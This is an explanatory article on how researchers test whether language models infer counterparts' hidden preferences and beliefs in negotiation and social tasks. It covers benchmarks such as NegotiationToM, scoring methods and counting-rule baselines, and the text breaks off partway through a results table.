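# Testing whether language models infer hidden beliefs and preferences in negotiation and other social tasks

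## What a hidden preference is and why negotiation exposes it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict or influence what they do. If you see a man at a bus stop repeatedly lean out to look up the road, and you conclude that he wants the bus and thinks it is late, you are using theory of mind. Psychologists have studied this ability in children, adults and apes since the 1970s. Researchers have more recently begun testing for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly because people have started to use these programs as advisers and negotiators.

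One form of the question narrow enough to answer with numbers is whether a model can work out a counterpart's hidden state from what the counterpart says and does. The counterpart is one of two parties who negotiate, play a game or just talk. Its hidden state is the set of preferences, limits or beliefs that the tester knows and the model does not.

### From a chimpanzee to Sally's marble

The term "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who wanted to know whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe a mental state directly and because assuming one helps predict behaviour. Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched short videos of a person struggling to get bananas, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a way to reach them. She picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials.

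Sarah may have understood that the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. But she might also have chosen what she would have done in the same cage, which would mean attributing a purpose to the actor but no knowledge. Or she might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it. Premack and Woodruff considered all three possibilities and proposed testing the second by changing the actor and seeing whether Sarah's choices changed too. A language model's right answer can likewise have several causes.

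Children can't pass the false-belief test, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983, by simply saying where an object really is. In the best-known version, Sally puts her marble in a basket and goes away, and somebody moves it to a box. The tester then asks the child where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because that is where she thinks it is. Young children say the box, but most learn to answer correctly during their preschool years.

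The test works only if Sally's belief is false. Bloom and German (2000) give the example of a person looking for food when there is chocolate in a basket. An observer who knows where the chocolate is may correctly predict that the person will look in the basket without knowing what the person thinks. If the person is wrong about where the chocolate is, its location is no longer enough to predict where they will look.

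Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that a model can still predict where Sally will look without attributing any belief to her, by using the rule "people look for things where they last saw them." This is one reason researchers reword such stories before trusting a model's answers.

### Wants, beliefs, and beliefs about the other side

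In Sally's story, it is obvious that she wants her marble, and the test is about what she believes. In a negotiation, each side usually doesn't know what the other wants. For example, an employer settling terms with a job candidate can try to infer what he wants, such as better pay or more days working from home. She can also try to infer what he believes, such as that the firm never goes above a certain salary, and what he believes about her, perhaps that she would give up almost anything to have him start early.

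It is easy to judge correctly what someone values but misjudge what she knows, and the persuasion task that Moore and colleagues designed depends on this. A persuader wants a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target cares about some effects of the proposals and not others, and knows only some of the facts. If she learns two particular missing facts, she switches to the persuader's favourite, but if she learns all the missing facts, she switches to a proposal he does not want. So a persuader who knows what she values but not what she already knows can fail by telling her too much.

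Beliefs about the other side are harder to test, because the belief to be inferred may be false. Suppose a job candidate wrongly concludes that the employer cares most about the start date, when she cares most about salary. If someone asks her what the candidate thinks she wants, the correct answer is "the start date". If she answers "salary", she has assumed that he knows her true priority. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks a model this question about its negotiating partner and scores the answer twice, against the priority the partner actually attributed to the model's side and against that side's true priority. An answer that matches only the true priority may just reflect the model's assumption that its partner knows that priority.

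### Why bargaining makes a good test

Li and colleagues chose negotiation largely because it makes hidden preferences measurable. Each side gets a private table of points, so its preferences are hidden from the other, but anyone who holds both tables can work out what every possible deal is worth to each side. The table the model has to infer also determines which deals are worth making. In a story about Sally, by contrast, a wrong inference lowers the model's score but has no effect on Sally.

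Negotiation also suits this kind of test because the evidence it provides is incomplete and a bit untrustworthy. In *Negotiating with other minds*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) had simple computer agents play Colored Trails, a board game in which two players start at the centre of a five-by-five board of coloured tiles. Each has a secret goal tile at least three steps away. Stepping onto a tile uses up a chip of the same colour, so the players bargain over chips before moving. If one player offers a grey chip for a black one, the other can work out, for each possible goal tile, whether the swap would raise the offerer's score. The other player can then rule out tiles for which it would lower the score, since a sensible player does not propose a swap that hurts their own position. Several possible goal tiles still remain after the offer.

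An agent that reasons like this has what de Weerd and colleagues call first-order theory of mind. A zero-order agent learns from experience which kinds of offer other players accept, but never represents those players as wanting anything. A second-order agent also considers what its own offers reveal. In one of their examples, the agent can choose between an offer that would let its partner rule out five possible goal tiles and one that would rule out only two. It can make the more informative offer if it expects to do better when its partner understands its needs, or an offer that points to the wrong tile if it expects to do better by bluffing. In their simulations, which used hand-built agents long before chatbots, first-order reasoning had limited benefits, while second-order reasoning helped a great deal because an agent could use its offers to communicate its interests.

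Honesty and bluffing can both help a negotiator because the two sides have mixed motives. De Weerd and colleagues compare negotiation to sharing a pie that the two sides can also enlarge. Both sides want to find the biggest pie, but they have opposed interests in how to cut it. Understanding the other side helps with finding the pie and with dividing it. In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) found that people who learned the other party's interests early earned more than those who learned them late, and that many never noticed interests they fully shared.

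### A job offer in numbers

An employer and a job candidate each have 100 points to divide among three issues. The employer puts 60 on salary, 25 on remote days and 15 on an early start. The candidate puts 25 on salary, 55 on remote days and 20 on an early start. These numbers are preference weights, which measure how much each issue matters to one party. A party earns all of its points for an issue if it gets everything it wants on that issue, and half if it gets halfway there.

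Salary and remote days are opposed issues, since the employer wants lower pay and fewer days at home and the candidate wants the reverse. They are also tradable, because the two sides weigh them differently. Negotiation researchers call tradable issues "integrative". An opposed issue that matters equally to both sides is "distributive", and one side's gain on it is the other's loss. The early start is a compatible issue, because both sides want it, though they may not know that they agree.

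Here is what four possible deals are worth.

| Deal | Employer | Candidate | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet halfway on all three issues | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Agree on the early start, meet halfway on the rest | 57.5 | 60 | 117.5 |
| Salary to the employer, remote days to the candidate, early start | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Salary to the candidate, remote days to the employer, early start | 40 | 45 | 85 |

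Meeting halfway on every issue looks fair but loses 50 points, a third of the available value. Of those, 17.5 are lost because neither side noticed that both wanted the early start, and 32.5 because they did not trade salary against remote days. The last row shows what can happen when the employer is wrongly convinced that the candidate cares most about pay. She concedes on salary and, to compensate, requires him to work in the office. Both end up worse off than if they had ignored each other's preferences and split every issue evenly.

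Whether they would sign such a deal depends on their reservation values. A party's reservation value is the worst deal it would still accept, measured here in points. Li and colleagues set it at 30 percent of each side's maximum, which is 30 points in this example. The zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that give both sides at least their reservation value. All four deals in the table are in this zone, so the employer and the candidate could agree to any of them, including the worst, and a measure that only counted agreements would treat all four as successes.

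Telling the deals apart requires the Pareto frontier, the set of deals that cannot be improved for one party without making the other worse off. The 75–75 deal is on it. From there, the employer can gain only by taking back some remote days, and the candidate loses 2.2 points for each point she gains. The candidate can gain only by getting more salary, and the employer loses 2.4 points for each point he gains. The frontier runs from a deal that gives the employer 15 and the candidate 100 (he gets his way on everything), through 75–75, to one that gives her 100 and him 20. Both ends lie outside the zone of possible agreement because one party would reject each deal.

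In practice, testers use a fixed set of outcomes, so they can find the frontier by comparing them all. Li and colleagues use five issues with five possible settings each, which makes 3,125 complete deals, and they calculate the value of every one.

Now suppose the employer can see only her own point table. The candidate proposes that she set the salary and he choose his remote days. If he is being straightforward, she can infer that he values remote days more than salary, but not by how much, and she learns nothing about the start date. He then says that he could start early but would want something for the inconvenience. He is bluffing, because he wants to start early himself. If she believes him and gives up a fifth of the salary issue in return, she ends with 63 points and he ends with 80. That deal is still on the Pareto frontier, but she has given up 12 points for something he would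 have done anyway. An efficient deal is therefore poor evidence that she understood him, so evaluators also need to consider her score.

### Watching and taking part

A test can put a model into this story in two ways. In a spectator test, the model answers questions about other people's interaction. It might read a transcript of the employer and the candidate and say which issue matters most to the candidate. In a participant test, the model takes part, perhaps as the employer, and its moves affect what happens next.

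Most of the well-known tests, including Sally's, are spectator tests. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format as a story, a question and a list of options, scored only on accuracy. In the paper's account of interaction, the model must estimate the other person's mental state at every turn from the conversation so far, then choose its next message based on that estimate and the task. The message changes the conversation, so the model must then estimate again. A multiple-choice question tests only the estimate.

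*Toward a second-person neuroscience* (Schilbach and colleagues, 2013) starts from the premise that people's social cognition is fundamentally different when they interact with others than when they only observe them. Psychologists who study children had already built tests that require the child to take part. Moore and colleagues describe one from 1999, by Call and Tomasello, in which a child looking for a hidden reward gets hints from someone else and has to realise when that person could not know where the reward is. In a later design, which researchers also adapted for great apes, the child has to help an experimenter who is struggling with one of two boxes. The premise may not apply to language models, which receive text whether they are observing or taking part.

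The difference between observing a negotiation and taking part in one also matters because a participant can seek out evidence, while an observer has only the transcript. If the candidate never mentions the start date, a reader can hardly be blamed for not knowing what he wants, but the employer can, because she could have asked. A participant has to notice what she does not know, find it out, and use the answer sensibly, and a model might be good at one of these and bad at another.

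One weakness of participant tests is that they give a model more ways to succeed without inferring what the other person believes or wants. Moore and colleagues make this complaint about open-ended persuasion experiments, where a model may win people over with memorised arguments, stock rhetoric or a fact they had not heard, without considering what they think. An employer can likewise reach the 75–75 deal by proposing trades more or less at random. Models are also harder to compare in these tests, because two models that negotiate with the same candidate will have different conversations, and one may get more information out of him by luck.

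Li and colleagues try to draw on both participant and spectator tests. They let models negotiate, freeze the transcript, and then ask a model questions about it, addressing the model as the negotiator in some runs and as an uninvolved analyst in others. The evidence is identical in either case. Strictly speaking, both are spectator questions, because the bargaining is over and no answer can change the deal. The deal itself records how the participants did.

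## How a test fixes the hidden answer and scores the guess

To score a guess about what the employer wants, a tester has to know the right answer. Much of the work of building a test goes into getting that answer and deciding how much credit a partly right guess deserves.

### Where the correct answer comes from

Researchers can assign people their preferences. *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation* (Chawla, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) uses CaSiNo, a collection of 1,030 written negotiations in which two people play campsite neighbours dividing packages of food, water and firewood. CaSiNo's creators randomly assigned each player a priority order, and the players then came up with personal reasons for it. Testers therefore get natural human language and know which priorities each player was given. But Chawla and colleagues found that some players gave away items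 they were supposed to value, out of empathy with their partner, and this misled the model the researchers had trained to infer priorities.

If nobody assigned the preferences, testers can pay annotators to read the conversation and label the sentences that express a need or make an offer. Chawla and colleagues point out that this is expensive and takes expertise. Bluffs can also fool annotators. In the job negotiation, the candidate pretends that an early start would inconvenience him. An annotator who believes him will label the early start as something he wants to avoid, and a model that makes the same mistake will be scored as correct.

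A program that generates point tables avoids both problems. Li and colleagues wrote one that never gives a side the same weight for two issues, so each side has exactly one top priority and one complete ranking. It also ensures that the two sides have different top priorities. But the scenarios are all rather alike, whereas real negotiators may get a better offer elsewhere halfway through, or want things they could never put a number on.

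Point tables fix only what a party wants, but if the counterpart is a program, the tester also knows what it will do and what it believes. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have models haggle over a price with a program that has three hidden traits: a reservation value, a degree of urgency, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Fixed rules turn these traits into offers, so the testers can calculate what an ideal observer would conclude from each offer. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) use programs that play repeated hide-and-seek. Some of the programs keep a running estimate of what the model will do next. The tester can look up that estimate in any round and compare it with the model's answer about what its opponent expects. With a human opponent, the tester would have to rely on the person's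 own report, which might be inaccurate.

Even when the tester knows the answer, the model may have no way to find it. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) have a model play the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect, and show it only the last ten rounds. One possible opponent copies the model's previous move, while another always defects. If both players have defected for ten rounds, the model can't tell these opponents apart, and naming the wrong one isn't a sign of bad reasoning. It is therefore unfair to expect a score of 100 percent. A better ceiling is an ideal observer's score or, if testers can't calculate that, a human expert's score as a rougher substitute.

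### Who plays the counterpart

A participant test also needs someone for the model to negotiate with. People are the obvious choice if the aim is to learn how well the model would do with people. But recruiting them for every evaluation is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat, as *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) notes.

Testers therefore often have a second language model play the part, since it is cheap, talks naturally and is always available. However, it can behave differently from a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people acting as customers in 165 airline and retail service tasks. The models were too cooperative. They supplied complete information early and tended not to push back when the service agent made a mistake, and the agent succeeded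 more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated retail customers made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones.

Neither study is about bargaining, where a language model might reveal less. But early disclosure would be especially damaging in a bargaining test, because if a simulated candidate opens by saying he cares most about remote days, the employer has nothing left to infer.

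Zhang and colleagues object to setting models against each other for a different reason. If the employer ends up with a bad deal, the tester can't tell from the result alone whether she misread the candidate or he behaved erratically. Li and colleagues have their models swap roles so that no model always has the easier one, but this doesn't explain any particular failure.

A programmed counterpart gives the tester the most control. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the program decides every price and every acceptance, and a language model only puts its decisions into words. Each model under test faces the same 1,800 scenarios, with the same hidden traits and random draws. The tester loses realism, though, because invented rules link urgency to concessions, and a model that reads this program well may not read a nervous job candidate well. Xie and colleagues likewise say that their opponents'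 stored beliefs are exact for those programs but are not validated as human mental states.

### How to find out what the model believes

The simplest method is to ask the model for its guess. Its answer, called a belief report, can be one issue, a full ranking, a set of weights, or a probability for each possibility.

If a tester interrupts the employer to ask what the candidate wants, she may start thinking about it when she otherwise wouldn't have. Experimenters have the same worry about people, whose later choices can change after they state a belief. With a language model, the tester can avoid this by copying the conversation and questioning the copy while the original continues. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) does this with the party game Mafia, in which a hidden minority tries to avoid detection. The Mafia side won 84 of 120 games with the questioning and 89 of 120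 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In their other, less reassuring check, they asked the same question five times at each of nine saved moments. Of the 90 pairs of answers from the same moment, 42 disagreed, so a tester who asks only once may get an answer that the model would not repeat.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tester can read that instead. However, the text may justify a choice the model had already made. Das and Dube therefore split the reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, they present a list of possible opponents and record the probability the model assigns to each, which shows when a belief forms and when it changes. They also delete sentences one at a time and measure how much the model's predictions for the later text shift. If deleting a sentence changes nothing, that sentence probably played no part in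 the decision. So far they have tried this on a single model with 14 billion parameters.

A tester can also infer what the model believed from its moves, but often many beliefs would explain the same moves. In hide-and-seek, a seeker will look left whether it thinks the chance that the opponent is there is 51 percent or 99 percent. A player can even win while holding a false belief. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, makes this point with a chess variant in which players secretly change which of their pieces counts as the king.

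Working backwards also requires an assumption about what the model is trying to achieve. Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, compared 679 offers that a 70-billion-parameter model made in CaSiNo negotiations with the best offer given the model's own report of its partner's priorities. Only 31 percent matched on their stricter criterion, but they counted an offer as best if it maximised the two sides' combined points. A negotiator who wants more for herself, or who opens high to come down later, would fail this test even if her beliefs guided every offer.

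With open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, researchers can try to measure what a model has inferred without relying on its words or moves. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) train simple classifiers called probes to predict a hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, from the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a move. Across Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, the probes beat the models' own reports on four of five kinds of hidden fact. Because a probe learns from the correct answers, it might be doing the inference itself, so Sobotka and colleagues also trained the same kind of classifier on the raw record of the game. This classifier came close to the probes only in predicting how often the opponent chose each action, and stayed near chance on harder targets such as the opponent's type. The models had apparently worked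 out something they did not report, but these results don't show whether they used it to choose their moves.

All these methods can disagree because nothing forces a model to base its moves on its report. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, propose a two-part check of whether a report could explain a model's choices. In the job negotiation, the first part would compare all the cases in which the employer reports a 70 percent chance that remote days matter most to the candidate. Remote days will matter most to some of these candidates and not to others. If the employer offers more remote days to the candidates who do value them most, her offers reflect something that her reports left out. The second part tests whether her choices shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. Yamin and colleagues applied this check to medical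 diagnosis, asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. The reports were incomplete, but only slightly for the strongest models.

### Scoring the guess

Suppose the model under test plays the candidate and has to guess how much each issue matters to the employer. The employer's true weights are 60 for salary, 25 for remote days and 15 for an early start. The model has learned nothing about the employer, so it assumes the employer's weights match the candidate's own and answers 25, 55 and 20. This is projection, which means attributing one's own preferences to someone else without evidence.

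The table compares his results on four common scores with what someone with no information would get. That person picks a ranking at random for the first three scores and spreads the 100 points evenly for the fourth.

| Score | Formula | Projection | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-priority accuracy | correct top priorities ÷ all cases | 0 | 0.33 on average |
| Exact ranking accuracy | fully correct rankings ÷ all cases | 0 | 0.17 on average |
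| Kendall rank correlation | (C − D) ÷ (C + D) | 0.33 | 0 on average |
| Distance between weights (lower is better) | half the sum of the absolute differences ÷ 100 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

In the Kendall formula, C is the number of pairs of issues that the guess puts in the right order and D is the number it puts in the wrong order. The candidate wrongly places remote days above salary but correctly places both above the early start, so he scores (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. He gets this credit only because he and the employer both care least about the start date. If most pairs of negotiators in a test resemble these two, a model could get a respectable average correlation without reading any messages. The candidate does worse on the distance between weights, where giving every issue the same weight would have scored better than his guess.

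No single score is enough. Top-priority accuracy ignores everything below first place, and exact ranking accuracy penalizes a swap of the last two issues as much as a complete reversal. Li and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for pairs with similar preferences and pairs with opposed ones. This would at least reveal a model that does well only when its partner's preferences are similar to its own.

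If the model gives probabilities, testers usually use the Brier score. For each option, they take the probability, subtract 1 if the option is true and 0 if it is not, and square the result, then add up the squares. Say the candidate puts a probability of 0.5 on salary being the employer's top priority, 0.3 on remote days and 0.2 on an early start. Salary is the true answer, so his score is (0.5 − 1)² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Lower scores are better. A uniform guess of one third each scores 0.67, and complete certainty in a wrong answer scores 2. On average, forecasters score best by stating the probabilities they really hold.

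Brier scores from different papers are often not comparable. Cui and Lin divide the total squared error by the number of options. They have six possible rankings, so a uniform guess scores 0.14 instead of 0.83. Xie and colleagues have two options and count the squared error for only one of them, so a 50–50 guess scores 0.25 instead of 0.5.

The Brier score also penalizes forecasters for randomness they can't predict. If an opponent goes left at random 70 percent of the time, a perfect forecaster says 70 percent every round and still averages 0.21 on Xie and colleagues' version. Their programs store the true probability, so the researchers can also measure the squared difference between it and the forecast, which is zero for the perfect forecaster. In their main comparisons of probability forecasts, they give an unusable answer the maximum error so that a model can't improve its average by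 failing to answer.

The deal needs a separate score, the share of joint value lost, which is 1 − (joint value of the deal ÷ highest possible joint value). The best deals in the job negotiation are worth 150 points to the two sides together. Agreeing on the early start and splitting the rest is worth 117.5 points, a loss of 22 percent. The deal in which the employer gives way on salary and insists on office work loses 43 percent.

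This score doesn't measure how the two sides split the value, and it is based only on the final deal, not the concessions that led to it. It is also of little use when price is the only issue, because any price that both sides would accept creates the same total value. Zhang and colleagues instead use surplus efficiency, the share of the available gain that the tested side secures.

### What a score has to beat

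A model that identifies the top priority 40 percent of the time does a little better than random guessing when there are three issues (33 percent) and twice as well when there are five (20 percent). With five issues, random guessing finds the exact ranking less than 1 percent of the time.

The chance level also has to reflect what a guesser could know from the rules. Joshi recalculates it every turn, because fewer candidates remain as pieces leave the board, and leaves out the opening turns, when the rules alone reveal which piece is royal. Li and colleagues' scenarios contain a similar small clue, because the two sides never share a top priority. A model that picked up on this could rule out its own top priority and guess among the other four issues, and it would be right 25 percent of the time.

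A model should also beat a constant guess. If 70 percent of the employers in a test care most about salary, then answering "salary" every time is 70 percent accurate. Assigning priorities at random, as in CaSiNo, prevents this. For probabilities, the usual constant is 0.5, which can be hard to beat. When an opponent's true probabilities stay close to 0.5, a model whose forecasts are far from 0.5 will do worse than one that always answers 0.5.

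Counting rules can also guess preferences, and programs that negotiate by exchanging structured offers have long used them. *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (2022), for example, treats the settings an opponent proposes most often as the ones the opponent probably prefers. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a negotiating program that updates such a count with every bid. If the employer proposes the same low salary in five offers while her demands on remote days go up and down, the rule ranks salary as what matters most to her. That ranking may well be right, even though the rule uses only her offers and not what she says.

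In conversation, the equivalent baseline is to count words. Chawla and colleagues built a ranker that uses only how often each of 500 common words appears. It got the exact ranking right 28 percent of the time, against 16 percent for random guessing. Cui and Lin's keyword rules improved the Brier score only from 0.139 to 0.134. A language model has to beat baselines like these before its score is evidence that it does more than pick up on repeated mentions of an item such as water.

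Outcome scores need baselines too. Zhang and colleagues include simple bargaining strategies that move each offer a fixed 1, 10 or 30 percent of the remaining distance to the reservation value, without modeling the other side. For negotiations over several issues, Li and colleagues use the average of all the deals both sides would accept as the baseline.

That average can be surprisingly high. If each of the three issues in the job negotiation has five evenly spaced settings, there are 125 possible deals, and 72 of them give both sides at least their reservation value of 30 points. A deal picked at random from those 72 loses 28 percent of the joint value on average, and has a 28 percent chance of including the full early start that both sides want. Meeting halfway on every issue does worse, losing 33 percent. A pair who notice that they agree about the start date and meet halfway on the other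 two issues beat the random deal's average by only six percentage points.

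## Inferring preferences from recorded negotiations

Spectator tests on recorded negotiations are the easiest way to check whether a model can infer preferences. *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces one built from the CaSiNo campsite negotiations, and several later papers reuse or criticise the test.

In CaSiNo, two players divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. A package is worth 5 points to a player if it holds their top priority, 4 if it holds their second and 3 if it holds their last. Chan and colleagues copied 395 CaSiNo conversations up to the end of each round, which gave them 2,380 partial conversations and about 13,800 questions.

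A desire question asks which item is a participant's high, medium or low priority. A belief question asks what one participant thinks the other's priorities are. The possible answers to both are the three items and "not given". An intention question asks what a participant is trying to do with a particular message, such as build rapport, appeal to fairness or find out what the other side wants. It has nine options, and more than one can be correct.

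Five graduate students labelled the desires and beliefs. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed most about top priorities and least about middle ones.

Here are the results for some of the models, all from 2023, when they reasoned step by step before answering. A desire or belief answer counts as correct only if all three priorities are right.

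| | Desire (%) | Belief (%) | Intention (micro F1, %) | Desire right throughout a conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 30 | 24 | 31 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | 28 | 21 | 37 | 1 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50 | 41 | 40 | 6 |
| GPT-4 | 63 | 58 | 35 | 18 |
| People | 91 | 91 | 84 | 75 |

These scores are now out of date, and even at the time they depended heavily on the question format. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 63 percent on desire when a single prompt contained all three multiple-choice questions, 40 percent when each question came separately, and 20 percent when it had to give a ranking. The 43-point drop from the first format to the last is larger than the 28-point gap between GPT-4 and people.

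The human score comes from the majority vote of three graduate students who followed the same instructions as the annotators. It therefore measures how well two groups of graduate students agree about what a conversation reveals, not how often people discover what a negotiator really wants.

### What the labels record

In Chan and colleagues' example dialogue, neither participant reveals a preference in the first two rounds, so the correct answer to every desire and belief question for those rounds is "not given". In the third round, the second participant says they really need food and don't care much for water, and asks for three firewood, two food and one water. The annotators label this participant's preference order as food, firewood, water. In the fourth round, the participant asks for three firewood, one food and one water, and the label changes to firewood, food, water.

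But CaSiNo players keep the same private ranking throughout, so at least one of those labels must differ from it. A model that worked out the private ranking in the third round and stuck to it would lose marks in one round or the other. Chan and colleagues explicitly distinguish the "global" ranking, which the player received at the start, from the "local" ranking, which the conversation has revealed so far, and they use the local one.

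The first participant's labels show how much judgement this takes. In the third round, this person prefers food to firewood because there is a forest nearby. In the fourth, they offer to give up two food for two water and all the firewood, but the label still ranks food first and firewood last. The annotators apparently treated this participant's demand for firewood as a bargaining move and the other participant's as a change in preference.

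This task is largely reading comprehension. Many answers are stated almost directly in the text, and a model gets no credit for a good guess that goes beyond it. If someone asks for firewood and says nothing else, the correct answer for their second priority is "not given", even if something about their situation makes water more likely than food. Scoring answers this way makes sense because the model never has to know something the conversation hasn't revealed, but a negotiator who waited until everything was explicit would miss a lot.

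The test still requires inference as well as finding the right sentence. Chawla and colleagues give the example of a camper who likes to go on runs, which suggests a need for water. The model also has to combine facts. GPT-4 sometimes identified a participant's highest and lowest priorities but failed to name the middle one, although only one item was left. This is a failure of deduction and provides little evidence about whether the model can understand people.

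The belief questions add less than they seem to. In the printed example, the label for what one participant believes the other wants matches the label for what the other actually wants in every round. If that holds generally, a model can reuse its answers to the desire questions without tracking who believes what. People scored 91.14 percent on both kinds of question, as they would if they treated them as the same question. The example also contains no false belief, which is what makes the question about Sally's marble informative.

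Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that models in their test only observe negotiations and don't take part. In *RecToM*, Li, Shi and Deng object that such tests only cover conversations that have already happened. Their test uses conversations about which film to watch, and adds questions about what a speaker will do next and whether a proposed next move would work. Models tended to answer that the proposed move would work, which would be a problem if they were used as advisers.

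### Later models and the private ranking

In *XToM*, Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025) translated 300 of the *NegotiationToM* dialogues into Chinese, German, French and Japanese, and had native speakers correct the translations. They tested ten models, including DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o. Most models' scores varied with the language, although the preferences in the dialogues were the same. This is some evidence against a general skill at inferring preferences, but a model may just understand one language better than another.

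Questions about plain facts can help separate these explanations. *XToM* doesn't include any among its desire, belief and intention questions, but it does in another part, which is based on conversations where some participants miss information. Models answered those factual questions well in all five languages but did much worse on the belief questions, with the exception of DeepSeek R1. A negotiation test could also include factual questions, such as how many packages of firewood someone requested.

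To check for memorisation, the researchers also asked models to continue dialogues from the dataset, and none reproduced the originals. This makes word-for-word memorisation less likely, but a model could have learned from these dialogues during training without being able to reproduce them.

Scoring against the private ranking is a harder test because the model has to infer preferences that people may not have stated. *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) included questions about a partner's priorities among its 35 tasks, which were built from CaSiNo and three other collections of human negotiations. GPT-4 did best, while most of the smaller open models did about as well as always giving the most common answer. As models saw more of the conversation, they got better at identifying the partner's priorities but worse at answering questions about their own side's.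 GPT-4 was much weaker at judging feelings. Its estimates of how satisfied partners were and how much they liked the other player correlated at only 0.39 with what the partners reported.

In May 2026, Cui and Lin published results on inferring negotiators' private priority rankings in CaSiNo, using the scoring protocol that Chawla and colleagues used in 2022. A prompted 70-billion-parameter model got the exact ranking right 37 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for Chawla and colleagues' best ranker, which was built on a language model with about 125 million parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model that Cui and Lin trained on the task got the exact ranking right 54 percent of the time and the top priority right 76 percent of the time.

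A much smaller model trained on these negotiations beat a large one that wasn't. Training may teach a model to understand campers, or just which phrases tend to go with which rankings in this dataset, and we can't tell which from the score. The result is also weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, which neither *XToM* nor Cui and Lin tested.

### Offers without words

A language model may do well on CaSiNo because people tell each other what they need. Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, removed the conversation and gave models only one side's offers, with the time at which that side made each one. The model had to estimate that side's preferences in full, in the form of an additive utility function:

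U(o) = Σ Wᵢ × Vᵢ(o)

Here o is an offer, Wᵢ is the weight of issue i, and Vᵢ(o) is how much the party likes the offer's terms on that issue, from 0 to 1. The weights add up to 1. In the job negotiation, the employer's weights are 0.60 for salary, 0.25 for remote days and 0.15 for an early start. If she gets halfway on salary and everything she wants on the other two issues, the deal is worth 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.70 to her.

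Counting rules can estimate this function too. The standard one, the frequency rule, assumes that people start with what they like best, concede as the deadline approaches, and hold out longest on what matters most. Whenever the other side repeats its previous offer on an issue, the rule adds 1 − t to that issue's score, where t is the share of the negotiation time that has passed. Dividing each issue's score by the sum of all the scores gives its estimated weight.

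Suppose all the scores start at zero and the candidate receives these five offers from the employer.

| Offer | t | Salary | Remote days | Start | Added for each repeated setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | low | 0 | early | – |
| 2 | 0.2 | low | 1 | early | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | low | 1 | early | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | low | 2 | early | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.8 | medium | 2 | early | 0.2 |

Salary stays the same in the second, third and fourth offers, so it scores 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.8. Remote days stay the same in the third and fifth, for 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The start date never changes, so it scores 2.0. Dividing each score by the total, 4.6, gives estimated weights of 0.39 for salary, 0.17 for remote days and 0.43 for an early start.

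The rule correctly ranks salary above remote days for the employer. But it ranks the start date first, although that is her lowest priority. She never moved on it because the candidate also wants an early start, so he never asked her to. The rule can't distinguish an issue that someone refuses to concede from one that nobody has contested.

It also estimates the value of each setting within an issue by counting. It divides the number of times each setting appears by the count for the most common setting. The employer proposed no remote days once, one day twice and two days twice. The rule therefore gives one and two days a value of 1 and no remote days a value of 0.5, although she likes no remote days best. Three days gets 0 because she never offered it. Five offers is a small sample, and Kuru and colleagues note that human negotiators typically exchange no more than about ten.

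### Models against counting rules

Kuru and colleagues compared eight language models with this rule and a variant that uses blocks of offers instead of pairs. The variant raises an issue's score only if the issue stays unchanged across two blocks while the other side appears to be conceding overall. Four programs with human-like concession strategies produced the offers in 60 negotiations of up to 20 rounds. The models and rules took no part in the bargaining. Each negotiation provided two inference tasks, one for each side.

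The negotiations covered five subjects from earlier research. Four had four issues each, and the fifth, called Island, had eight issues with two settings each. Each subject had between 240 and 625 possible deals.

The main measure is the Spearman correlation between two rankings of every possible deal, one by estimated value and one by true value. A score of 1 means the rankings match exactly, and 0 means there is no relationship between them. The averages below are calculated from the scores Kuru and colleagues report.

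| Subject | Frequency rule | Block variant | Average of eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.80 (o4-mini) |
| Holiday | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.80 (GPT-4o) |
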